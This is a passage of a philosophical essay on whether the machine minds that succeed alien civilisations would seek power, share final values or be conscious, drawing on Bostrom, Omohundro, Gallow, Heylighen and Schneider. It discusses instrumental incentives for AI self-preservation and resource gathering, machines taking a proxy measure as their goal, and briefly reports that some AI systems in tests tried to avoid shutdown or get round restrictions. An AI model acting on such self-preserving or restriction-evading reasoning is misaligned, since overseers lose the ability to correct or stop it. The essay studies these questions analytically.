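A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on how we count outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a sealed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world has three, the same arithmetic implies that 97 agents in 100 will go to Dreamland and stay there for ever. A power-seeking machine would then be easy to divert. But if the prediction is wrong, because any sensible agent would see that 97 ways of counting sheep are much the same, then we cannot predict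 behaviour by counting states. The three-in-four result therefore needs outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about. Staying on in the real universe probably offers more of those than shutting down, but nobody knows how to count them.

### Gallow's critique

Gallow accepts that power and resources would often be useful, but argues that this doesn't mean an agent will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he has no intention of trying to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. A prediction about an agent's behaviour has to account for the downsides of trying and the value of what the agent could do instead.

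To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly drawn desires. Every possible history of the world has the same expected value to it, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much it likes one history is independent of how much it likes any other. He proves that in a single decision between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to seize a planet.

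His result is compatible with the three-in-four example. Suppose an agent that stays on gets one of the three outcomes at random instead of choosing. Staying on is then worth the average of three random values, which is as likely to be below a fourth random value as above it. The odds that staying on is better fall to one in two, so its whole advantage came from being able to choose again later.

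When there are more than two acts, Gallow finds a bias in single decisions towards acts that leave less to chance. By "bias" he means only that the agent picks an act more often than it would if all the acts were equally likely. Suppose two of its three options lead to known outcomes and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the outcomes' values follow a normal distribution, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time and each of the known outcomes about 35 per cent. In decisions with several steps, he also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources as such.

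The biases Gallow finds in *Instrumental Convergence?* can work against each other. An act that opens up more choices usually makes the future harder to predict, and Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

These figures depend on how we assume goals are distributed. If the three outcomes in the earlier example were so alike that every agent valued them equally, each agent would draw only two values, one for those outcomes and one for shutdown, and half the agents would shut down. If the makers had built their machines to want shutdown once a job was finished, all of them would eventually shut down. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of crimes they could have committed does not make their help a matter of luck.

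Critics have objected that Gallow's distribution is unrealistic, since an agent that likes one history will probably like others that resemble it. He replies by asking which distribution they would use instead. That question is hard to answer for machine successors. Somebody would have designed or trained them, so their goals would not be random. But we know nothing about the designers, so a random draw may fairly describe our ignorance. In that case, we can use it to work out what to expect given how little we know, but we learn very little from it about how such machines actually turn out.

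A stronger reply to Gallow is that single decisions leave out most of what makes survival useful, because a surviving agent can make further decisions, and a mind that runs a civilisation makes a great many. Gallow's own results for decisions with several steps also support this, though he warns that keeping choices open is not the same as staying alive or gaining power. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues without using a distribution that an agent that stops too early does worse at any goal that takes time to reach. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of an incentive but not its size.

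How strongly a mind would pursue these goals matters a great deal. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may value the welfare of people elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to expect most long-lived machine minds to have some interest in staying intact and supplied with energy. How much else they would sacrifice for this depends on their final goals, which the thesis does not specify.

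### Could such goals be preconditions of thought?

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, goes further than Bostrom. She argues that keeping one's autonomy and continuing to operate are "universal prerequisites for intelligence", which any thinking system must have whatever its goals. As evidence, she compares systems as different as trees, slime moulds, octopuses, economies and AI, and finds learning, memory, problem-solving and autonomy in all of them.

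If she were right, convergence would be much stronger than Bostrom claims, because it would not depend on an agent's goals at all. But most of the systems she compares are alive, and every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Natural selection would have made these systems protect themselves whether or not intelligence requires it. Even so, intelligent animals do not always protect themselves. Most octopus mothers stop eating while they guard their eggs and die at about the time the eggs hatch.

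A mind can also need something without seeking it. Every mind needs energy, but AI systems on Earth do not have to look for it, because people supply it. In tests, some of these systems have tried to avoid shutdown or get round restrictions, but they learned from human writing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about machines that aliens would build.

### Rivals, limited goals and divided minds

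Much of Omohundro's argument relies on competition. Rivals can exploit an agent with circular preferences by charging it for each trip around the circle, so it has a strong reason to become consistent. A mind with no rivals faces no such pressure. Bostrom agrees that an agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker. A mind with no rivals also has no arms race to win, and it may avoid inventing weapons that could destroy it if it ever became divided.

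Bostrom expects even a mind without rivals to want more resources, because gathering them would take very little effort once it could build self-replicating probes. Rivals could make expansion less attractive, for instance if they had already claimed everything within reach. He admits that we do not understand what a superintelligence should do if it is unsure whether others exist. Any machine that succeeded its makers in a galaxy with no sign of other civilisations would probably face that uncertainty.

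An agent with a goal it can fully achieve may still have a reason to keep using resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to count them again in case it made a mistake. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent doubt and each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. If the machine values what each check uses up at a millionth of the value of the paperclips, it stops after four checks. If it places no value on what the checks use up, it never has a reason to stop. A limited goal therefore limits an agent's use of resources only if the agent also cares about what it uses up, or is content with being nearly certain.

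Omohundro describes another way a mind might stop doing what it was built to do. A chess robot whose goal is to raise an internal counter of games won could change the counter and never play again. It would still have a reason to protect the counter, so it might still try to preserve itself.

The thesis is hardest to apply to a mind with many loosely joined parts. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup" instead of a society of individuals. Self-preservation would have no clear meaning in such a mind, because the survival of any particular body or personality would matter little. Preserving goals would still make sense, since a goal might last by passing from one set of parts to another.

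The parts may also want different things. Omohundro notes that a group of rational members can behave irrationally because the members are in conflict. Suppose three parts of a mind vote on how to use spare energy. The first ranks defence first, then research, then growth. The second ranks research first, then growth, then defence. The third ranks growth first, then defence, then research. Defence beats research, research beats growth, and growth beats defence, each by two votes to one. The whole therefore has circular preferences, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, even though each part's preferences are consistent. A very old machine civilisation might likewise consist of parts that all seek resources and still show no consistent aim as a whole.

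## Whether their final values would agree

Even if separate machine minds all gathered energy and protected themselves, they could want the energy for unrelated purposes. Most writers on the subject think that these purposes would vary without limit, that they would reflect the species that built the machines, or that they would converge.

In this section, two minds agree if they would rank the possible futures of the universe in the same order. They can disagree even if their goals are described in the same words. If two machines each want as many paperclips as possible to exist, they agree, because a paperclip made by either counts for both. But if each wants a high reward for itself, neither gains when the other succeeds, as Bostrom (2024) points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. Philosophers call a goal of this kind indexical, because what "itself" refers to depends on who has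 the goal.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill serves one goal as well as another, much as a route-finding program works equally well for a trip to a hospital or a casino. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

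Bostrom gives several reasons why a clever mind might not see that counting grains of sand is pointless and stop. The first comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have a standing desire strong enough to override any belief that favoured stopping, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire such beliefs. Its makers might also have built it so strangely that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

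Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in how he planned to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that Bostrom's replies rely on the possibility of final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Anything can serve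 as the reward, so the goal can be changed without changing the rest of the agent. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, but Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the separation would fail in practice. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go some $4 \times 10^{88}$ ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities. No agent can examine them all, so it needs a way to see at once what is relevant. Animals do this with their values, which draw their attention to food and danger and away from almost everything else. Heylighen concludes that an agent with one rigid goal and no other values would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

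Chess programs suggest a reply to Heylighen. Their only goal is to win, and they beat every human player while examining a minute fraction of the possible games, because they are good at judging which positions tend to lead to wins. A mind does need some sense of what is relevant, but that sense could serve one odd goal as well as many ordinary ones. Heylighen could fairly answer that the world, unlike chess, has no fixed rules. His argument is more persuasive about which minds are easy to build than about which are possible.

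Possibility and likelihood are easy to confuse here. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which goals a superintelligence could have, so it gives no reason to think that all goals are equally common. Bostrom himself thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values. Suppose a civilisation's machines end up with goal $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of what happens elsewhere. The chance that the machines of two civilisations share a goal is then

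$$p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + \cdots$$

Suppose we pick two civilisations at random and compare the machines they produce. If a million goals are equally likely, the chance that the two machines share a goal is one in a million. If 90 per cent of civilisations produce machines with the same goal, the chance is at least 81 per cent. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both figures. Expecting the values of separate minds to differ without limit therefore requires the further premise that nothing about how civilisations make machines strongly favours some goals over others.

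### The mark of the makers

Darwin thought in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, whereas hunger passes and leaves only a faint memory. An animal that had failed its companions because it was hungry would therefore feel dissatisfied when it looked back. Once the animals had language, the group could tell each member how to behave, and habit would strengthen both their social instincts and their obedience to the group.

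Darwin thought that beings raised under different conditions could have different ideas of right and wrong. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had limited theirs by killing infant girls.

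Michael Ruse's *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* (1985) considered whether human morality would apply on other planets. Ruse, a philosopher of biology, regards morality as a product of evolution, so on his view what counts as wrong on Andromeda would depend on how Andromedans evolved. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson argued against the idea that ethical premises, like mathematical ones, hold regardless of our evolutionary history. They argued that an intelligent alien species could easily evolve rules that it considers highly moral but that people find repugnant, and gave cannibalism and the killing of parents as examples.

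The values of an evolved species would also be hard to write down, which would make them hard to pass on to machines. Heylighen argues that evolved agents have many values and no single utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome one overall score. Natural selection gave them separate mechanisms that each respond to signs of some danger or opportunity. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, while fear and attachment deal with other problems. These mechanisms often conflict, as when a hungry person overeats and remembers their diet only afterwards. A species therefore has no single list of priorities to pass on, and two groups of engineers from the same planet could build machines with quite different values.

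### What passes from a species to its machines

Training material is one way a civilisation's values could pass to its AI. Heylighen points out that a language model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly answer with something like "wrong", because the people whose writing it learned from would have done so. He takes this as evidence that such models absorb ethical values along with knowledge. But a model trained on the writings of Darwin's hive-bee people would just as readily learn that killing one's brothers is a duty.

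*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) gives some evidence of how strong this channel is. It describes tests of whether written principles could shift language models away from a human-centred outlook. The models kept returning to that outlook, and each family of models also had persistent tendencies of its own. We would expect shared human text to produce a common outlook. The differences between families suggest that each developer's choices matter too, though these are early results from a handful of related systems.

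Designers can deliberately give a mind values they do not share. A guide dog, for example, does not want what its owner wants. Heylighen observes that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive. If other species did the same, their machines might all begin with the goal of serving their makers, but that goal would be indexical, since each machine would serve a different species. A machine that outlived its makers would have nobody left to serve, and what it did next might depend on details its designers never thought about.

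Some machines might instead start as copies of a brain, and Schneider expects that many alien ones would. Bostrom thinks a faithful copy could inherit the original's motives, but warns that the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

Accident is the least predictable channel. Engineers train a machine with some measure of success, and the measure always leaves something out. Heylighen gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which tends to produce more papers but worse ones. A machine trained on such a measure may end up with the measure itself as its goal. Machines could end up with very different values this way, but Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all such failures, across all civilisations, push them in the same direction. If so, their values would agree because every species had made the same mistake. Nobody understands the mechanisms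 well enough to say how likely this is.

A machine can later change the final goals it starts with. It usually has reason to protect them, but Bostrom lists several reasons to alter them. One of its goals might be to become the kind of agent that cares about compassion. It might also delete part of a goal to save memory, if the situations where that part matters almost never arise.

Values can also drift by mistake. Suppose a machine redesigns itself every thousand years for a billion years, and each redesign has a one-in-a-million chance of altering its final goal. The chance that the goal survives all million redesigns is about 37 per cent. If the machine keeps three separate copies of the goal, compares them after each redesign and corrects any copy that differs from the other two, the goal is lost only if at least two copies are altered in the same redesign. The chance of this over the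 billion years is about three in a million.

Backups can protect a machine's goal from copying errors, but they don't help if the machine decides to change the goal or if the goal stops making sense. For example, "protect our children" would need a new interpretation once the makers no longer had children. A machine with one sharply defined goal could probably keep it almost indefinitely, but one that inherited a mix of evolved values would have more to reinterpret and more inconsistencies to resolve. The machines whose values start out most like their makers' may therefore lose that resemblance fastest.

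### Moral truths that any mind would find

Sidgwick's superior bee is an early example of the third view, that values converge. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that we can know by reason that one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. If he was right, separate minds could discover this just as separate mathematicians can discover that there is no largest prime number. A superintelligence should find such truths more easily than we do. Bostrom argues in his 2024 paper that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, there is little reason to suppose that our species is better at finding them than minds that surpass us in every other field.

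Moral truths would make values converge in this way only if every sufficiently rational mind both discovered them and was moved by them. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* describes the view of the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, who believes that the wrongness of rape is a brute fact, true without any further explanation. But he traces our ability to perceive such facts to our long childhood, which required parents to stay together and other adults to help. An alien species without that kind of childhood might never perceive them, and neither might a machine, which might have no childhood at all.

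The philosopher Sharon Street has used the example of intelligent social insects, much like Darwin's, to argue against views such as Wielenberg's. Wielenberg responds that such insects are so unlike us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would allow them. That doubt is reasonable for evolved insects, but it does little to rule out machines with an insect's values, because engineers can build things that would never evolve.

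Bostrom gives the best reply to this route. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. A defender might answer that no mind could excel at everything else and lack only this faculty. Heylighen cites a little evidence from AI systems. In the studies he cites, language models that reason better also reason better about moral dilemmas, and some apparently reach the highest of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, where people argue from universal principles. But these models learned from human moral philosophy, and Kohlberg based his stages on human beings, so the studies cannot show that a mind with no human teachers would come to reason about morality in the same way.

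### The gains from cooperation

Powerful minds might also come to share values because doing so benefits them. In a 2024 paper, Bostrom proposes that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. His reasons are that the universe may be infinite or immensely large, and that some theories in physics imply other universes. He is much less sure that the observable universe contains anyone else.

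The host's members might develop norms even if they want different things, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting. They could bargain where they can meet, and otherwise each could work out what the others would probably do and act accordingly. Bostrom therefore thinks we should build any superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen" that would respect these norms and keep some of its resources for its own purposes.

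The key premise is that no member can simply impose its will on the rest. *What can we say about the cosmic host* observes that a rule that holds only because a stronger party can enforce it with negligible effort is domination, not a norm. Civilisations may differ in age by a billion years, so their powers may be very unequal.

The same post suggests some norms that cooperative civilisations might share, including giving moral weight to every being whose welfare matters and giving special priority to preventing extreme suffering. Bargaining alone would not produce these two norms, because powerless creatures have nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. They would benefit only if some powerful party happened to care about them.

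The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that agents can have reason to cooperate even if they never meet or communicate. He began from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose you play against an exact copy of yourself. Your copy will almost certainly make the same choice as you, so if you cooperate, that is strong evidence that your copy will too. In a large enough universe, Oesterheld reasoned, many distant agents think about this problem much as you do. If you give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to yours.

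Critics object that your choice has no effect on whether a distant agent cooperates, so you may as well keep your resources. Philosophers have disputed this kind of reasoning since the late 1960s without settling it. Even if Oesterheld is right, the case for cooperating weakens as minds become less alike, and machines that originated separately may be very different from one another.

### A bargain between two civilisations

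Suppose two civilisations, the Gardeners and the Calculators, each control 100 stars, 20 of which have a living planet. The Gardeners want as many living planets as possible to survive anywhere. The Calculators want as many stars as possible to power computers anywhere, and using a star this way kills any life around it. Without a bargain, the Gardeners protect their 20 living planets and leave their other 80 stars idle, while the Calculators use all 100 of theirs.

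They could do better. The Calculators could spare their 20 living planets if the Gardeners built computers around their 80 lifeless stars. Forty living planets would then survive and 160 stars would power computers. Suppose the building work costs the Gardeners as much as the loss of five living planets, so that the bargain is worth 35 to them. The results are:

| | Calculators keep the bargain | Calculators break it |
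|---|---|---|
| **Gardeners keep the bargain** | Gardeners 35, Calculators 160 | Gardeners 15, Calculators 180 |
| **Gardeners break it** | Gardeners 40, Calculators 80 | Gardeners 20, Calculators 100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the Gardeners gain 5 by breaking the bargain and the Calculators gain 20, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it.

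If they can observe each other, each can promise to keep the bargain for as long as the other does. Let $R$ be what a civilisation gets when both keep it, $P$ what it gets when both break it, and $T$ what it gets by cheating a partner that keeps it. Cheating pays only until the news arrives. If $\delta$ is the weight a civilisation gives to results after that delay, compared with the same results now, it should keep the bargain when

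$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The fraction is $5/20$ for the Gardeners and $20/80$ for the Calculators, or one quarter for both. If they live 500 light-years apart, each can discount the future by up to about 0.28 per cent a year and still find honesty worthwhile. If they live on opposite sides of the Galaxy, 100,000 light-years apart, the limit falls to about 0.0014 per cent. Bargains over such distances therefore need extremely patient partners, or partners that can prove in advance what they will do. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a machine could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had this goal.

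Now suppose the two can never observe each other. Let $q$ be the chance that the Calculators keep the bargain if the Gardeners do, and $r$ the chance that they keep it if the Gardeners don't. The Gardeners can expect $15 + 20q$ from keeping it and $20 + 20r$ from breaking it, so keeping it is better when $q - r$ is more than one quarter. The same is true for the Calculators. Oesterheld's reasoning implies that two very similar minds could meet this condition. His critics would set $q$ equal to $r$, because neither side can influence the other. Both sides would then break the bargain. Each side would also have to guess what the other wanted.

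The bargain also requires both civilisations to care about what happens in places they do not control. If the Gardeners cared only about their own planets, the Calculators would have nothing to offer them. The two goals must also be compatible enough for both sides to gain from a trade, which they would not be if the Calculators wanted every living planet dead.

Finally, neither side can be much stronger than the other. If a war would leave the Calculators with either all 200 stars or none, they should prefer to fight if their chance of winning is above 80 per cent. The threshold would be higher for a mind that is easier to satisfy. Bostrom points out that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If the Calculators' satisfaction grew with the square root of the number of stars, they would need an 89 per cent chance of winning to prefer war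 to the bargain.

The two civilisations could replace their original goals with a single one that counts each star powering computers as 1 and each living planet as $w$. For any $w$ between 1 and 16, a mind with this goal would follow exactly the plan they agreed on. It would spare every living planet, since $w$ is more than 1, and build the Gardeners' computers, since $5w$ is less than 80. The civilisations would share a final goal if both adopted this one, but if they only signed the agreement, they would behave alike and still want different things.

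### Restraint as a condition of survival

Values could also converge because minds with other values die out. In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) modelled how populations might spread between the stars. They also argued that aggressive civilisations do not survive long after inventing weapons that can destroy them, and that those that survive have already learned to live with others in mutual respect. They thought this had to be true "with very high precision" of every state and individual, because a single exception could be fatal. Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) likewise describes some civilisations that limit what they may do and survive their dangerous period, and others that perish.

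They also applied the idea to growth, arguing that a civilisation cannot be both long-lived and rapidly expanding, according to Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes them as saying that a society of immortals must control its population more strictly than one of mortals. The same would apply to machines that do not age and can copy themselves.

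Selection like this can have a strong effect without changing any mind's values. Suppose only 1 per cent of civilisations start out restrained. If the rest have a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying themselves each year, and the restrained ones have a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, more than 99 per cent of the civilisations that survive 10,000 years will be restrained.

This result depends on aggression remaining dangerous to those who practise it. If just 1 per cent of the aggressive civilisations became as durable as the restrained ones, they would make up about half of the survivors. This could happen if a single ruler, or a single machine, defeated every rival on its planet. Nobody would then be left to fight a self-destructive war, and the winner need not have learned to respect anyone. A civilisation could also be peaceful at home and ruthless towards strangers, as many human states have been.

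Nautilus objects that such arguments commit a "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that every member of every species behaves alike. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) also questions Sagan's motives. Sagan wanted humanity to disarm, and he needed to explain why the many civilisations he hoped existed had stayed silent. The theory served both purposes, though that does not make it false.

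Even if Newman and Sagan were right, the survivors might agree about very little. A machine may limit its growth and avoid war because it wants to last long enough to calculate more digits of pi. Restraint would then be an instrumental goal, which could serve almost any final goal.

### What each view predicts

Suppose we could examine many old machine civilisations and the species that built them. Each view predicts a different pattern:

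| View | What we would find |
|---|---|
| Values differ without limit | Final goals unrelated to one another and to the makers' biology |
| Values keep the mark of the makers | Machines from one species more alike than machines from different species, and the youngest most like their makers |
| Moral truths | Agreement that grows with intelligence, even among machines made by hive-bees or solitary hunters |
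| Cooperation | Similar conduct among minds of comparable power, with different uses of whatever each keeps for itself |
| Restraint | A wide range of values among young civilisations, and almost no aggressive ones among the old |

Two of these views, in their strongest forms, could each be refuted by a single discovery. An ancient civilisation that still lived by conquest would contradict Newman and Sagan's claim about every state and individual. A superintelligence that understood morality as well as anyone but was indifferent to it would show that moral truths do not move every rational mind. The other views concern how values vary between civilisations, so testing them would require several machine minds whose makers had never met.

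## Whether such minds would be conscious

A machine could remember, plan and hold a conversation without feeling anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. By this definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't. Seth adopts the definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which is about what a system can do.

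Conscious Entities points out that a superintelligence would almost certainly have what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, because it could use its information to solve problems and make plans. Whether it would have experiences is much less clear. Dougan's inference from the lack of visible alien civilisations to unconscious machines does not help answer this, for the reasons given earlier, so the arguments here concern what such machines are made of and how they came to behave as they do.

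### Why it matters

Moravec thought people could take pride in machines that replaced them. That would be harder if the machines felt nothing. A galaxy full of unconscious superintelligences might contain superb science and engineering, but nobody in it would enjoy or suffer anything. Schneider worries in Nautilus that consciousness may be "a blip" in the history of the universe. Most people would be dismayed to learn that they would never be conscious again, though a few philosophers doubt that consciousness matters this much.

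Whether such machines are conscious may also affect how they treat us. Schneider suggests that a conscious machine could reason from its own experience to recognise ours. People do something similar with animals, which is why most of us recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. Even so, a silicon mind might wonder whether carbon-based brains can feel anything.

Consciousness would not guarantee kindness, since people eat pigs while believing that pigs feel pain. Kindness does not strictly require consciousness either. If almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, an unconscious machine could have the goal of protecting every creature with a brain.

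### Schneider's case that consciousness may be rare

Schneider argues that the most intelligent minds might not be conscious. The features that make a system good at processing information may differ from those that make it conscious, so consciousness might appear only if someone deliberately engineered it. Companies that make robots to look after the elderly, clean up nuclear reactors or fight wars also have reasons to avoid consciousness, because they could face accusations of slavery or a ban on their products if the robots turned out to be conscious.

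Her third reason is efficiency. In people, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention and focus, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely largely on unconscious processing. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might not need slow, deliberate attention.

The point about makers holds only if they know which designs are conscious. Humans don't, and a species without that knowledge could create conscious machines by accident. Some makers might also insist on consciousness, especially if they planned to copy their own minds into the machines.

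The argument from efficiency depends on an expert eventually running out of new problems. But a superintelligence with equally capable rivals would keep meeting situations it had not foreseen. It might handle them without conscious experience, since the link between novelty and consciousness in humans may be peculiar to our brains. Schneider has described how consciousness could disappear, but there is little reason to think it usually would.

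Schneider's estimate has varied. In "Alien Minds", she judged that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious. Her Nautilus essay, first published in December 2016, was more pessimistic. More recently, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she argues that chatbots call themselves conscious because they learned from human writing about consciousness. She puts systems grown from living neurons, and chips that closely imitate neurons, in a "Grey Zone" where scientists cannot yet tell whether a system is conscious. She now thinks consciousness depends on a system's physical details, so two machines running the same program could differ in whether they feel anything.

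### Testing with brain chips

Schneider has proposed a way to test whether silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a small part of a person's brain, in an area involved in conscious functions such as attention or working memory, with a chip that does the same job. The person would then report whether any part of their experience was missing. If it was, engineers would try another chip. If every silicon chip failed over many years, the cause would probably be silicon itself. If the surgeons eventually replaced the whole brain and the person never noticed a loss, Schneider would conclude that silicon can support consciousness.

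*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) objects that Schneider's chip test will not persuade the people it is meant for. Suppose the brain checks whether it feels thirsty by querying one region, and a chip has replaced that region. A good chip sends back the same signal the neurons would have sent, so the person sincerely reports feeling thirsty whether or not the feeling is still there. People who distrust the report of a wholly silicon brain therefore have the same reason to distrust reports made while the brain is being replaced part by part, and the test is unnecessary for people who already trust the silicon brain's report.

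This objection seems right. The test would also reveal little about alien machines, which might contain no silicon and work nothing like a human brain.

Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed another test, based on conversation. Researchers would keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, and then ask it, for example, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If it readily understood ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies, it would probably be drawing on its own experience. An alien machine would never have read human philosophy, but it might have read its makers', so we would have to know what they had taught it before its answers could count as evidence.

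### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, try to address the question without relying on a theory of consciousness. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever goes on inside it. They assume that at least a thousand such species arise in the observable universe over its history, or about one for every billion galaxies. They argue that if only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be strangely privileged, much as if the Earth were at the exact centre of the universe, and that we should assume we have no such privilege unless we have evidence of it.

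Some rare things need no explanation. Any particular sequence of five playing cards is improbable, but only a hand such as a royal flush makes us suspect a trick. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that being conscious among unconscious species would be more like the royal flush, because consciousness matters so much.

Belonging to a conscious minority of 10 per cent would take only moderate luck, so it would not follow that most sophisticated species are conscious. They therefore add a principle of symmetry. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others are not, we should expect an important difference between the two groups, such as an inability to learn flexibly among those that are not conscious. If we know of no such difference, we should assume that an alien is conscious unless we find good reason for doubt.

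A calculation shows why they need this extra step. Let $f$ be the share of sophisticated species that are conscious, and suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If we count ourselves as one species picked at random, finding that we are conscious lowers the chance that $f$ is below $x$ from $x$ to $x^2$. The chance that fewer than 2 per cent are conscious falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500, but the chance that fewer than half are conscious falls only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4.

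Even this limited conclusion depends on whether we can treat ourselves as a random sample. If only conscious beings can wonder about their own consciousness, we were bound to find ourselves conscious, however rare consciousness is. Carter made the same kind of point about the origin of life. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define observers by their behaviour, so that members of an unconscious species that wrote philosophy papers would count. The argument works with that definition, but a sceptic can fairly ask in what sense any of us might have been one of those unconscious beings.

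The figure of a thousand species is also uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues estimate a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If there were only one or two other sophisticated species, it would not be very surprising for us to be the conscious one.

### From different bodies to different materials

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, extend the argument to what minds are made of. A substrate is the physical material in which something is realised, as a cup can be realised in glass or ceramic. Their argument has three premises:

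1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species over its history.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

If all three are true, consciousness does not require the particular materials found in life on Earth.

The support for the second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of 20 amino acids, but the same elements could form about $10^{54}$ such sets. Researchers have found thousands that would do about as well as ours by certain measures. In sulphuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus and may be common elsewhere, molecules could have carbon backbones and use silicon for many of the attached parts. But life with silicon backbones is almost certainly impossible, according to work that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite.

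The third premise relies on the Copernican principle. It assumes that at least 20 per cent of the thousand species are conscious, since we would be suspiciously lucky to be conscious if the share were much smaller. It would then be odd if all 200 or more conscious species shared our chemistry.

The conclusion is plausible but modest. Pober and Schwitzgebel count a substrate as substantially different if its basic molecules differ from ours. A creature with unfamiliar amino acids would qualify, but it might still be made of living cells that feed, grow and repair themselves, and it would have much more in common with us than with a computer.

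The appeal to luck is also weaker for machines than for unfamiliar organisms. If there were a thousand kinds of living body and only one, chosen arbitrarily, could be conscious, the chance that it was ours would be one in a thousand. If instead all living things could be conscious and machines could not, our being on the conscious side would take no more luck than winning a coin toss, and no luck at all if there were a good reason why life matters to consciousness.

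### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober do not make the same presumption about a machine built to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. Their simplest example is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When people say hello, they usually intend to greet someone. The toy says it only because its designers copied a human sound that children would take as a greeting, so the sound is no evidence that the toy intends anything.

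A mimic has a feature that resembles a feature of something else, called the model, and has it because of how some audience reacts to the resemblance. Harmless gopher snakes, for example, shake their tails in dry brush, which sounds like a rattlesnake and frightens off predators. The rattling sound is good evidence of venom when it comes from a rattlesnake, but not when it comes from a gopher snake.

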